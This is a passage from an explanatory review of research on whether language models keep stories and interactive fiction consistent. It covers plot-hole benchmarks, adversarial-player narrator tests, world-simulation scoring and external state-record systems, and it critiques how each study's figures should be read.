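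The models reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting, such as a man wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than when it clashed with a character's traits. People's reading times showed no such difference. The team suggests that the models rely more on general knowledge of restaurants than on what the story established about the character.

### The sleeping dragon

Human authors also contradict themselves. Dr. Watson's war wound, for example, changes place between two Sherlock Holmes stories. Ahuja and colleagues compared human-written stories with models' rewrites of them to find out whether models make more of these mistakes.

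The researchers first chose a judge using their test of planted plot holes. To build the test, they had GPT-4o list the facts in a story's first act and rate how much each mattered later. They kept facts of medium importance, because reversing a trivial fact changes nothing and reversing a central one makes the plot nonsensical. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the story with one of these facts reversed, and the researchers joined the later acts of this version to the original first act. They kept the result only if a model that knew which lines had changed found a contradiction in at least four of five attempts.

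The test has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals. In the harder version, a model has to say whether a story has an error and, if so, identify the conflicting sentences. A program that always answers "no error" scores 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67, about the same as the English students (0.68), and GPT-4o scored 0.58. On the longer stories, the best model scored 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for always answering "no error". More reasoning didn't reliably help. When o3-mini's reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

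The team then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check of each reported error, to compare stories before and after models rewrote them. It flagged errors in 31 percent of 200 original fairy tales and in 45 percent of GPT-4o's summaries of them. Every other model's summaries had a higher rate than GPT-4o's. When models moved old tales to the present day, the rate rose from 14 percent for the originals to 27 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku's versions and 53 percent for GPT-4o-mini's.

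In one of the original tales, a prince sets out to rescue the Flower Queen's daughter from a dragon. He learns that the dragon is asleep for a year. He meets the daughter at balls given by the dragon's mother, and they run away together after the third night. The dragon's brothers wake him, and he chases the couple. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary includes the year-long sleep and the chase but leaves out the brothers, so the dragon goes from asleep to awake without explanation.

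Whether this is a contradiction depends on how much a reader may fill in. The summary says that the dragon "discovers their flight", so a generous reader could infer that he woke up. GPT-4o-mini's summary of another tale is a clearer case. In the summary, a merchant sells the same cat three times in three places, while in the original, the cat comes back to the ship after every sale. In GPT-4o-mini's modern version of a ghost story, three men sit down in a living room, and an hour later one of them walks in through the back door.

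The model had the full tale in its input when it wrote the summaries, so it didn't have to invent or remember anything. But it kept some sentences that didn't make sense without the ones it dropped. The same error could occur whenever a model condenses the early chapters of a long story to save space.

The reported rates need correcting for the judge's mistakes. On short tales, this judge wrongly flags about 14 percent of intact stories and catches 63 percent of flawed ones. If it is equally accurate on the adaptations, about 27 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's and 80 percent of GPT-4o-mini's contain an error. For the summaries, the true increase may be larger than the reported rise from 31 to 45 percent, because the judge raises more false alarms on longer texts and the original tales were longer than their summaries. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

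### What does a low error rate show?

A story may have no contradictions because the model kept track of the story's world, or because the story contained little to track. Length is the easiest factor to correct for. GPT-4o never wrote more than 3,000 words for ConStory-Bench, although the prompts asked for at least 8,000. Among the newer models in Wan and Chen's study, only 21 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts were within 20 percent of the requested 10,000 words, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

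Dividing the number of contradictions by the number of words doesn't correct for how much a story asserts. One ConStory-Bench prompt asks for a story about a dog that has to give up table scraps because of pancreatitis. A model can write 9,000 words about the owner's worries and hardly change the state of anything, while a heist story of the same length might depend on who has which key in every scene.

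Suppose a model makes a mistake 1 percent of the time when a new sentence depends on an earlier change. If the dog story has five such sentences, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. If the heist story has a hundred, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The model tracks state equally well in both stories, but a benchmark would score it as far more consistent on the first.

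A familiar plot also makes contradictions less likely, because the typical continuation is usually the right one. Dogs stay with their owners, and people open cabinets with their own keys. A model can get such facts right from general knowledge without using what the story has established. De Langis and colleagues found greater sensitivity to settings than to characters, which suggests that models do this to some extent. Predictable stories may also be dull, and Ma and colleagues point out that a story without contradictions can still be flat.

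A high error rate is easier to interpret than a low one, because if a merchant sells a cat he no longer has, something went wrong. To make a low rate equally informative, a tester could count the times a later scene depends on an earlier change and report the share that the model gets right. The best test would be stories in which the typical continuation is wrong, such as the one where Tom walks off with Anna's coat.

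## What happens when a player can change the story?

A model that writes a story alone chooses every event, so it can avoid contradicting itself about the key by never mentioning the cabinet again. In an interactive story, a player decides what to try next. Suppose the player is Anna, and Tom has just walked off with the key in the coat pocket. The narrator model, the language model that tells the story and decides what the player's actions cause, has to respond to whatever the player types:

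- "I try to open the cabinet." This is an attempt, and it should fail because Tom has the key.
- "I unlock the cabinet with my key." This assumes something false, that Anna still has the key.
- "I fetch the crowbar from the shed." The story hasn't established whether there is a crowbar, so the narrator can allow it or not.

The second input tests whether the narrator can uphold the canon, the facts the story has established so far, against a player who denies part of it. A model writing alone never faces this test. The essayist Gwern suggests that a game can easily rewrite hidden facts until they have visible consequences, but must not change what the player has observed. A mystery game, for example, can't keep changing the culprit after the player has inspected the clues. By this rule, the narrator may invent a crowbar but may not put the key back in Anna's hand.

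### AI Dungeon

*AI Dungeon*, which Latitude launched in 2019, made this kind of game popular. Bai and colleagues describe it as the point at which the language model itself became the engine of the game's world. Earlier text adventures had prewritten worlds, but in *AI Dungeon* the model made up the world as it went along. Players could type actions, speech or sentences of the story itself, such as "The dragon drops dead."

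The model also lost track of earlier details. In *What is the Memory System?*, Latitude admitted that players' choices become meaningless "if the AI forgets those choices after a few thousand tokens". Another help page, *Why does the AI forget or mix things up?*, told players to write important details in a memory box that always stayed in the context window. If the model still got them wrong, players could ask for another attempt, reword the memory or correct the text, so in practice the players kept the story consistent.

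The programmer Ian Bicking (2025) describes a different problem with such games. A player can win by steering the story until success is the natural next event, whatever the facts are. Bicking's own text adventure, *Intra*, therefore has a language model rewrite the player's input before another prompt determines what happens. For example, the game changes "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement" to an attempt to provoke a disagreement. When this works, the player can't declare the outcome, but Bicking doesn't report how often it does.

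### A hundred films and a difficult player

Ma and colleagues presented NCP-Bench, the set of 100 film-based stories mentioned earlier, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It measures how long a narrator can keep a story consistent while a player works against it. On average, a story has 17 opening facts, 12 rules and 15 plot steps. Some rules set an order. In *Iron Man*, for example, Tony Stark must be captured before his surgery. Others require something to stay true for part of the story, such as his captors not knowing about the armor he is building. The rest are goals the player has to achieve.

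Each turn has three stages:

1. The player, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model that sees only the story so far, writes one action. Its instructions are to choose whatever is most likely to expose an inconsistency while staying inside the story's world.
2. The narrator model replies in up to 150 words.
3. A judge, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the reply contradicts a fact, breaks a rule or ignores what the player did. The narrator may block an action if it explains why.

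If a second check confirms a conflict, the run ends. Otherwise, the judge updates the list of facts and the next turn begins. A run succeeds if the player achieves every goal. Each run is limited to 100 turns.

At every turn, the narrator received the current list of facts, the rules and the earlier narration. It also had instructions not to accept facts the player made up. So when the narrator contradicted a fact on the list, that fact had been in its input.

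Even so, only 42 percent of stories from GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, lasted 20 turns without a conflict. That is equivalent to a 4 percent chance of failure at each turn. Of all 600 runs, 3.5 percent reached turn 100 without a conflict. The last three columns below give the percentage of runs that ended with each kind of conflict. They can add up to more than 100 because one reply can contain more than one kind.

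| Narrator model | Average turns | Plot steps completed | Fact contradicted | Rule broken | Player ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55 | 32 | 23 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65 | 47 | 12 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66 | 54 | 11 |

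Contradicted facts were the most common failure for every model. But a story can run for a long time without being good. GPT-5.2's stories lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2's but completed fewer plot steps, only one or two of about 15. A narrator that lets very little happen has few changes to keep track of. This may also explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, outlasted four newer ones.

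Ma and colleagues checked that the task is possible by having a human author narrate *Iron Man* for the same kind of player. In one session, the author handled all 19 of the player's actions, completed all 13 plot steps and achieved every goal. In another, the author kept the story going for 100 turns without a conflict. On the same film, five of the six models failed within four turns. GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but got no further than the first plot step. The human sessions show that a narrator can satisfy both the player and the rules, though one author and one film are too few to tell how people would do on average.

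### Would another judge agree?

The three judges that assessed GPT-4o-mini's stories agreed closely on contradicted facts, as described earlier. They differed more on broken rules, which they found in 26, 32 and 41 percent of runs. This check covered only one narrator, so it doesn't show whether another judge would rank the six models in the same order.

False alarms probably don't explain the low survival rates. Experts disputed only four of the conflicts in GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs. Those runs lasted well over 2,000 turns in total, so the judge raised a false alarm about once every 600 turns, whereas the average run ended after about 25. The true survival rates could be even lower, because reviewing how runs ended wouldn't reveal conflicts that the judge had missed earlier.

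### A friendlier player and a better memory

Ma and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player, who stays in character and follows the story. In a third test, they used the difficult player again, this time with HiAgent, which adds a layered working memory to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge in all three tests. The figures in brackets are conflicts per 100 turns, calculated from the published percentages and average lengths.

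| Setup | Average turns | Fact contradicted | Rule broken | Player ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 22.2 | 60% (2.7) | 26% (1.2) | 13% (0.6) |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% (1.2) | 9% (0.2) | 18% (0.4) |
| Difficult player, HiAgent | 30.1 | 59% (2.0) | 4% (0.1) | 38% (1.3) |

With a cooperative player, the rate of contradicted facts per turn fell by more than half. The percentage of stories with a contradicted fact hardly fell, because the stories were twice as long and so had twice as many chances for one. The share of stories in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13 to 18 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that this happened because a cooperative player gives the narrator more to acknowledge, but the rate per turn fell here too, so the longer stories are enough to explain the rise.

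Nineteen runs with the cooperative player reached turn 100, compared with 3 runs with the difficult player. None of those 19 achieved all the goals, while 2 runs with the difficult player did.

HiAgent nearly eliminated broken rules and reduced contradicted facts per turn by about a quarter, but it ignored the player twice as often per turn. Ma and colleagues think this is because HiAgent summarizes past events, and a summary can lose the details of what the player did. They didn't test this explanation, but it resembles the failure with the sleeping dragon, where a model's summary left out the event that woke him.

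### Losing track or giving way

If a narrator lets Anna open the cabinet while Tom has the key, the model may have lost track of the key, or it may represent the key's location correctly and still go along with the player. Ma and colleagues think both happen. They argue that a model has to reconstruct the state from the conversation at every turn, and that models tend to accept a player's claims because they prioritize helpfulness over consistency. The two problems would need different remedies, since better memory wouldn't stop a model from going along with the player.

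The best evidence for losing track comes from the runs with a cooperative player, who wasn't trying to break the story. Of those runs, 56 percent ended with a contradicted fact. Several failures that Ma and colleagues describe also have no obvious connection to player pressure. In a story based on *Alien*, the facts placed Dallas on the bridge, but the narrator put him in a doorway without explaining how he got there. In one based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, an inflated raft was deflated in the next scene. Since the facts were in the narrator's input, "losing track" here means failing to use a fact, as when ChatGPT went back to the empty mailbox in *Zork*.

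The evidence for giving way is weaker. The difficult player raised the rate of contradicted facts from 1.2 to 2.7 per 100 turns. If a model loses track equally often with both players, pressure accounts for the additional 1.5, a little over half of the difficult player's total. The real share is probably smaller, because a difficult player also takes the story into unusual situations, where the typical continuation is more likely to be wrong.

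Ma and colleagues don't count how many contradictions followed a false claim by the player, and none of the real failures they describe in detail shows a narrator accepting such a claim. In an example they label hypothetical, Stark says that he activates his armor and flies away, although he hasn't built any yet, and the narrator describes the flight. The player's instructions also focus on other kinds of pressure, such as accusing someone too early, getting into places too soon and making absurd requests.

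Some narrators had the opposite problem and blocked the player's actions. In a story based on *Casino Royale*, the player pointed out two suspects to security, and the narrator replied that both had vanished. In one based on *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, and the narrator wrote that the player had deleted it unsent. GPT-5.2 contradicted the fewest facts but ignored the player most often, so some of its consistency may have come from giving the player too little influence. The instructions may have contributed, because they gave the next plot step priority over obeying the player.

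The model's knowledge of the films may also have caused errors. In the story based on *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the narrator used Indiana Jones's line about snakes before the scene where the player was supposed to learn that he fears them. The model probably knew the line from its training data, and an original plot would have avoided this problem.

A tester could separate the two explanations by copying the story just before the false claim and asking the model there where the key is. If it answers "with Tom" but then lets Anna use the key in the original story, it has deferred to the player. If it answers "in the hall", it has lost track of the key. The tester should also replace the false claim with the neutral input "I try to open the cabinet". If the cabinet still opens, the false claim didn't cause the error.

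### Keeping a world running

Weixing Chen and colleagues removed the pressure in their World Agent benchmark of September 2026. In its main part, a story arrives in rounds, and the model has to make the same events happen in a separate world stored by a program. It does this with commands that create objects, define what they can do and trigger events, rather than by writing prose. The program rejects badly formed commands but doesn't add anything the model leaves out. The model doesn't choose the events and can't see what will come next, which is also true of a player's actions.

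Suppose one round reads, "Tom came home. Anna unlocked the cabinet and read the letter." The model has to carry out four events, because Tom must also give Anna the key. The benchmark gives two scores:

completion = (required items achieved) / (items required),

relation = (relations satisfied) / (relations required).

The items are mostly events, plus any objects and abilities the model had to create and any prohibitions it had to follow. The relations specify which events must cause, precede or overlap with others. In a causal relation, every cause must finish before the effect begins.

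In the example, each of the four events has to come before the next, which makes three relations. If a model has Anna unlock the cabinet before Tom hands over the key, all four events still happen, so completion is 4/4. But the handover comes after the event it should make possible, so the relation score is 2/3. If the model leaves out the handover, completion is 3/4 and the relation score is only 1/3, because the missing event belongs to two relations. The cabinet ends up unlocked in both cases, so checking only the final state would miss both errors.

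Each of the 31 stories has three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the program already contains the objects and everything they can do. At the hard level, the model has to define what the objects can do. At the extreme level, the model receives only a map. Three models completed the full set, and the table shows their average completion and relation scores.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Extreme |
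|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.49 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

Most of the drop in completion comes between the easy and hard levels, when the models first have to build part of the world themselves. After that, completion barely changes, and Qwen-3.8 Flash improves slightly. The other two models' relation scores keep falling. In one stress-test story with 287 scored events, DeepSeek's relation score fell from 0.89 at the easy level to 0.30 at the hard level and 0.13 at the extreme level.

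Eight models ran a subset of nine stories. Qwen-3.8-Max was the best, with 0.81 for completion and 0.74 for relations. The others scored between 0.69 and 0.75 for completion and between 0.51 and 0.63 for relations. Half of the eight are cheaper "Flash" versions, so these results may understate what the best models can do. Causal relations were the hardest at the extreme level, with an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.68 at the easy level.

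Weixing Chen and colleagues conclude that models can complete events without organizing them correctly. The scores don't establish this, because a relation also fails when one of its events is missing. If a model completes a share c of the events, misses the rest at random and orders the completed ones correctly, a relation between two events holds with probability c². For DeepSeek at the easy level, that is 0.875², or 0.77, and its relation score was 0.76. At the extreme level, the calculation gives 0.44 and the score was 0.49. The match is only approximate, since the completion score doesn't count only events, but missing events could explain most of the gap between the completion and relation scores. They could also explain why causal relations score lowest, because an effect with several causes needs all of them to be present. To show that order is a separate problem, the benchmark would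 have to report how often relations fail when all their events took place.

### Predicting what the world will do

The benchmark's other part has six small worlds that change by fixed rules. The models had to list which entries in each world's record would change and their new values. The results are F1 scores, as explained earlier.

When the models had the detailed rules but no feedback, the five best scored between 0.56 and 0.72. When they had only descriptions without all the numbers, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15. Weixing Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the worlds work. But, as they acknowledge elsewhere, nobody could work out the missing numbers without feedback. The models did much better at identifying which rules would apply, with scores between 0.28 and 0.50.

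Feedback made more difference later in a run. With the detailed rules but no feedback, the models' average score fell from 0.68 at the start to 0.44 at the end. When the models controlled a character and saw the true result of each action, their average score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, even without the detailed rules. A model narrating an ordinary interactive story gets no such feedback, because its own replies are the only record of what happened.

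The models also had to predict how the world would be different if their character had made another choice earlier. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GLM 5.3 to 0.59 for Kimi K3, though Kimi's figure comes from a single set of runs. A narrator needs a similar ability in order to give a player's choices different consequences.

### A program's state and a reader's

The two benchmarks treat omitted story details differently. A reader of "Tom came home. Anna unlocked the cabinet" will assume that Tom gave Anna the key. In the World Agent benchmark, leaving out the handover is an error, because the program would still record the key as being in Tom's pocket. In NCP-Bench's second check, the judge is instructed to dismiss a suspected conflict if only a linking detail is missing. A model could therefore narrate the scene acceptably but fail to update the world, so low World Agent scores don't imply that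 the model's stories would contradict themselves.

The program can check whether the cabinet was locked when Anna opened it, but it can't check whether Anna would read a private letter to a neighbor unless someone has written a rule about it. A narrator can also describe events out of order, a difficulty NCP-Bench avoids by using only stories told in chronological order.

The relation scores also depend on the model judge that decides which events happened. If the judge wrongly decides that the handover never happened, every relation that includes the handover fails.

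Keeping the story's state in a program helps with a difficult player, because typing "I unlock the cabinet with my key" doesn't by itself move the key. But if a language model translates the player's words into updates, it can still accept the claim and record that Anna has the key. Latitude advertises its newer game, *Voyage*, as having solved this problem. Its April 2026 announcement contrasts the "agreeable improvisation" of most AI systems with its own engine, which enforces the rules and tracks what each character owns. The announcement doesn't report how often players can still get around the rules by making false claims.

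## Does an external record of the story world help?

Players of *AI Dungeon* wrote important facts into a memory box by hand. Story-writing systems can automate this with a state record, a list or database of the story's current facts that a program keeps outside the model. *PlotMachines* (2020) wrote stories from outlines one paragraph at a time, with a memory that tracked both the outline and the story so far. *Re3* (2022) used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. For each passage, *Re3* built a new prompt from the plan and the story's current state, then made small edits where the passage conflicted with earlier ones.

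### One event in five steps

Later systems repeat roughly the same five steps for each scene, though some skip a step or change the order. In the story about the cabinet, the key is in the pocket of Anna's coat, and in scene 3 Tom puts on the coat and walks to the village.

1. The system retrieves the facts that matter for the scene, here that the coat is in the hall and the key is in its pocket. A search for entries that mention Tom would find neither.
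2. The model writes the scene with these facts in its input. It can still ignore them, for example by having Tom take the coat from a chair upstairs.
3. A model extracts what has changed. It should report that Tom now has the coat. The scene never mentions the key, so if the record lists the key as "in the hall" and not "in the coat pocket", the model also has to infer that the key has moved.
4. The system checks the changes against the record. It may overlook a conflict, or treat "the coat" and "Anna's brown coat" as two different things.
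5. The system stores the changes. If it adds the coat's new location without removing the old one, the coat is in two places.

An error in the record can outlast the scene that caused it. If the system fails to record that Tom left with the key, it will approve scene 5, in which Anna uses the key, because the record still lists the key at home. Small error rates also compound, as they do in a rollout. If each step works 98 percent of the time, all five steps work only about 90 percent of the time.

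The system also needs a rule for cases where the record disagrees with the prose, which is all that readers see. Most story-writing systems treat the prose as correct, so the record is a set of notes that may be wrong. In a game run by a program, the program's record is treated as correct, so if it lists the key in Tom's pocket and the narrator puts it in Anna's hand, the narrator has made a mistake.

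### Facts with a beginning and an end

*FACTTRACK* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assigns each fact a period during which it holds, so that a system can distinguish a contradiction from an ordinary change. A language model splits each event into pre-facts, which must be true before the event, and post-facts, which are true after it.

Suppose scene 1 of the cabinet story runs from time 0 to time 1, scene 2 from 1 to 2, and so on. Scene 2 has the post-fact "the key is in the hall", which holds from time 2 until scene 3's post-fact, "Tom has the key", replaces it at time 3. Scene 5 begins at time 4 and requires the pre-fact "Anna has the key". FactTrack extends a pre-fact backwards until it meets a conflicting pre-fact. Scene 3 requires the key to be in the hall at time 2, so scene 5's pre-fact extends back only to then and covers the time from 2 to 4.

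If a pre-fact covers the time from l₁ to r₁, and a conflicting post-fact from an earlier event covers the time from l₂ to r₂, FactTrack reports a contradiction when

l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ r₁ ≤ r₂.

For Anna's and Tom's claims to the key, the inequality is 2 ≤ 3 ≤ 4 ≤ ∞, so FactTrack reports scene 5. It doesn't report the key's time in the hall, because that ended at time 3, before Anna needed the key.

Lyu and colleagues tested FactTrack on 90 story outlines of 39 events each. GPT-4 rated how contradictory each reported pair of events was on a scale from 1 to 5. With the whole outline as context, the pairs that FactTrack found using GPT-4 averaged 3.13, compared with 2.86 when GPT-4 read the outline and listed contradictions itself. Using the much smaller LLaMA2-7B-Chat, FactTrack's pairs averaged 2.05. When the same model compared events directly, its pairs averaged 1.64, hardly better than random pairs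 (1.62).

The periods seem to have contributed little. Without them, the average fell only from 2.39 to 2.36, although Lyu and colleagues call this component critical. Most of the benefit probably came from splitting events into simple facts. FactTrack also raises many false alarms. In a set of documents, some with contradictions, GPT-4o-mini alone found 6 percent of the contradictory ones, and 89 percent of its reports were correct. With FactTrack it found 63 percent, but only 53 percent of its reports were correct. A writing system that acted on all these reports would rewrite many sound scenes. The study didn't test whether FactTrack makes finished stories more consistent.

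### Replacing the earlier text with notes

Wan and Chen tested finished stories in September 2026. Their system, NSTAgent, writes each chapter from an outline and a record. The earlier chapters are not in its input, but the model can search or reread them and correct mistakes in them. The record has three parts: the current condition of each character (including location, knowledge and possessions), past events that may matter later, and promises the story still has to keep, such as an unexplained clue. After each chapter, the model replaces the entries of characters who have changed and removes promises that the story has kept.

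The main baseline uses the same outline but replaces the record with a summary that the model rewrites after each chapter. Each rewrite can drop a detail that seems minor, such as what is in a coat pocket. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words near the end of the story, as counted by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Writer and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
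| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

In 100,000-word stories, NSTAgent produced 39 percent fewer contradictions than the summary system with DeepSeek and 23 percent fewer with GPT-5.6 Luna, at about the same cost. In 10,000-word stories, it made no significant difference with GPT-5.6 Luna.

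The record accounts for only part of this gain. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Removing the tools for consulting and correcting earlier chapters instead raised it to 9.8, so access to the original wording mattered at least as much as the record. A more elaborate record can also do harm. DOME, an older system that stores the story as a network of entities and relations, made about 3,500 model calls per story, and its stories with DeepSeek had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when DeepSeek wrote the story in one go.

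### What is true and what characters believe

If a record holds only the true facts of a story, the model may write characters who act on facts they don't know. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (September 2026) gives the example of Leo, who leaves a key in a drawer. While he is away, Mara moves it into a hollow book. If the model receives only the key's true location, it may send Leo straight to the book. The paper's system, NarraWorld, also stores Leo's belief that the key is in the drawer, so he looks there first. In the cabinet story, Anna should likewise go to the hall for her key before she thinks of Tom.

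NarraWorld also keeps separate records of unresolved plot developments and possible continuations. Before retrieving anything, it has a model work out what the next passage depends on. If the request is to rewrite a betrayal scene, for instance, the system should also retrieve the friendships the betrayal affects. This addresses a weakness of the first step in the loop, where a search finds only what the request mentions.

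The tests used GPT-5 as the writer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 200 stories from ConStory-Bench. Stories written with NarraWorld had 0.185 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.200 when the writer received the full story so far and 0.385 when it used Graphiti, a general memory system for AI agents. Human readers found almost no difference between NarraWorld and the full story (0.095 and 0.096), but found more errors with Graphiti (0.289). NarraWorld's notes therefore seem to be about as good as the full text, though they average only 3,231 tokens. Stories written with three other memory systems had between 0.96 and 1.22 errors, not much better than those written with no retrieved memory (1.35).

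NarraWorld's rate is less than a twentieth of the lowest rate in Wan and Chen's table, although both teams used the same judge model. Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between the two studies.

In *MUSE*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) saved character profiles, scene plans and other decisions in files for use in later stages of writing. With three of four models, the finished stories had fewer errors per word than those from every other story system they tested. But MUSE also uses rules from a writing manual, role-play and revision, so the result doesn't show how much the files helped.

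### Letting a program decide

Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues (2025), in *STORY2GAME*, had GPT-4o-mini write a story and turn it into a text adventure. For every action, the model lists what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards, then converts both lists into code. For example, unlocking a cabinet would require the player to have the key, so the command would fail if another character, Tom, had it. When a player tries something that has no code yet, the model writes the code and may add new objects, such as a hammer for breaking a bucket.

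Between 93 and 97 percent of the story's own actions worked, depending on the story's length, but between one and three of the eight stories in each length group had an action that failed. The test also made success easier by moving people and objects to the right room whenever they were somewhere else. Of 90 new actions, about 80 percent ran, and the researchers themselves judged that about 60 percent did what a person would expect. The model often caused failures by calling the same object "Key" in one place and "Metallic Key" in another. Code can also run and still be wrong. For example, an action might mark a bag as dropped but leave it in the player's inventory, so the bag follows the player around. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the game with a narrator that has no program, so they don't report whether the program improves consistency.

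*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) keeps the whole world in structured files. When a player walks into a tavern, the system first gathers the relevant entries. A model then writes the narration and proposes a change, such as setting the player's position to the tavern. The program accepts the change only if it has the right format, the character is allowed to change that entry, and the move obeys the game's rules. It then saves the new state and logs the change, so that someone can trace how the world reached its current state.

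The program checks the proposed change but not the narration. It also can't keep a fact consistent if the files have no entry for it. In a 24-turn session, a character's missing finger switched between the left and right hands because the files didn't record which hand it was. Huang, Li and Fang report no measured gain. Their trials covered one to three scenes, and the model judge's scores varied too much to be useful. They have planned a study with players but not yet run it.

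In *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026), a program handles the map, dice and fights, while a language model tells the story. A separate model decides whether each player's action is allowed, which may make it harder for players to persuade the narrator to allow an invalid one. Each map square can hold notes about what happened there, such as an object being broken, and the narrator receives them when a player comes near. This works well for a smashed chest, but a note about a key would stay in the hall after Tom had carried the key away.

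Nine experienced players tried CriticaLLM with small or older models. Eight found the story coherent or fairly coherent, but eight also saw strange behavior, and six noticed some mismatch between the story and the map. Six also found it at least fairly easy to get around the checks. Berlaimont and colleagues had no baseline for consistency, so the survey can't show whether the program helped. The separate judge also had problems, such as forbidding a player to shoot an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical.

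### Twelve designs, 6,048 stories

Most of these studies compare whole systems that differ in several ways. Yuqi Chen and colleagues designed WSE-bench, published in August 2026, to test individual components. They used six Qwen models and six stronger "frontier" models: GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini-3.1-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.2. Each model continued stories from 42 starting situations, set in a Chinese city in the year 1100, a simulated American-style town called Smallville, and seven plays, including *Hamlet*.

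Each story has five characters and up to 20 steps. At every step, the player, who controls one character, picks one of three options from the previous scene according to a fixed random sequence. The 12 designs combine three choices:

- Characters: the narrator decides what the other four characters do, or one extra model call proposes their actions, or each character has its own call.
- Planning: before each scene, a model may arrange the proposed actions into a plan of at most 12 story beats.
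- Memory: after each scene, a model may update a structured record of characters' conditions, relationships and other lasting facts.

The experiment produces 6,048 stories, one for each combination of 12 models, 42 situations and 12 designs. Every design gives the model the complete story so far, so the experiment tests whether a record helps when no earlier text is missing from the input.

Three scores run from 0 to 100. Coverage is the percentage of planned steps that the system produces. Consistency is the survival rate averaged over the 20 steps, using the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Richness combines how often something meaningful happens (Q) with how varied these developments are (B), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

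R = 100 √(QB).

A story full of similar fights would have a high Q but a low B. The table shows how many points each component added or removed on average. The last two rows compare separate calls for each character with a narrator that decides everything.

| Component | Models | Coverage | Consistency | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen | −18.0 | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| Memory | Frontier | −14.1 | +0.3 | −2.4 |
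| Planning | Qwen | −13.7 | +4.7 | −5.9 |
| Planning | Frontier | −5.5 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Separate characters | Qwen | −1.1 | −12.0 | +7.0 |
| Separate characters | Frontier | −7.5 | −2.7 | +14.6 |

Memory did not reliably improve consistency. For frontier models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.3 to +2.0, so a large benefit is unlikely. Planning made frontier models' stories richer but less consistent. Almost all of the added richness came from designs with extra calls for the characters, where the plan had several proposals to coordinate. Planning may have made the Qwen models' stories more consistent, but this is uncertain, with an interval from −1.0 to +11.9. On the stricter score, which assigns zero to steps that no story reached, planning lowered their consistency by 22.9 points.

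Richer stories have more facts to keep consistent. This could explain part of the effect of planning and separate characters, but it would not explain why memory didn't help.

### Why memory cut stories short

Updating the record requires another model call after each scene. If that call failed, usually for a technical reason such as an answer in the wrong format, the story ended. This happened in 43 percent of the Qwen stories that used memory and 25 percent of the frontier stories that did. The 1,021 failures prevented 12,672 later steps. The scenes already written were still valid, and a system that kept the old record after a failed update could have continued. The loss of coverage is therefore a drawback of this design, but not necessarily of state records in general.

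Yuqi Chen and colleagues also tried to trace contradictions to their origins by searching the preceding material for matching words. They traced fewer than 1 percent to the memory record. Most had no clear origin in the recorded material, so false entries were probably not the main problem. The record may have lacked the relevant fact, or the narrator may have failed to use it. The most common contradictions were about time, for which the record had no separate category.

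### Can both results be right?

The positive results mostly come from comparisons in which the writer couldn't see the whole story. NSTAgent did better than a summary, which discards details that a record or a search can preserve. WSE-bench added a record to a history that already contained every fact. NarraWorld fits this explanation because it did much better than weaker memory systems but only about as well as giving the writer the full text.

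Story length also matters. A WSE-bench story has at most 20 steps, while NSTAgent's clearest gains came in stories of 20,000 to 100,000 words. With GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent's record was no better than a summary in 10,000-word stories. Yuqi Chen and colleagues' result therefore provides little evidence about novels that exceed the context window, or that fit but are too long for the model to use reliably.

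The systems also use their records differently. WSE-bench's memory extracts and stores changes, but doesn't search the earlier text or reject a scene that conflicts with the record. NSTAgent can reread a chapter and correct it. However, extra memory doesn't guarantee consistency. When Ma and colleagues added HiAgent's memory to GPT-4o-mini in NCP-Bench, the stories lasted longer, but almost the same share of runs ended with a contradicted fact.

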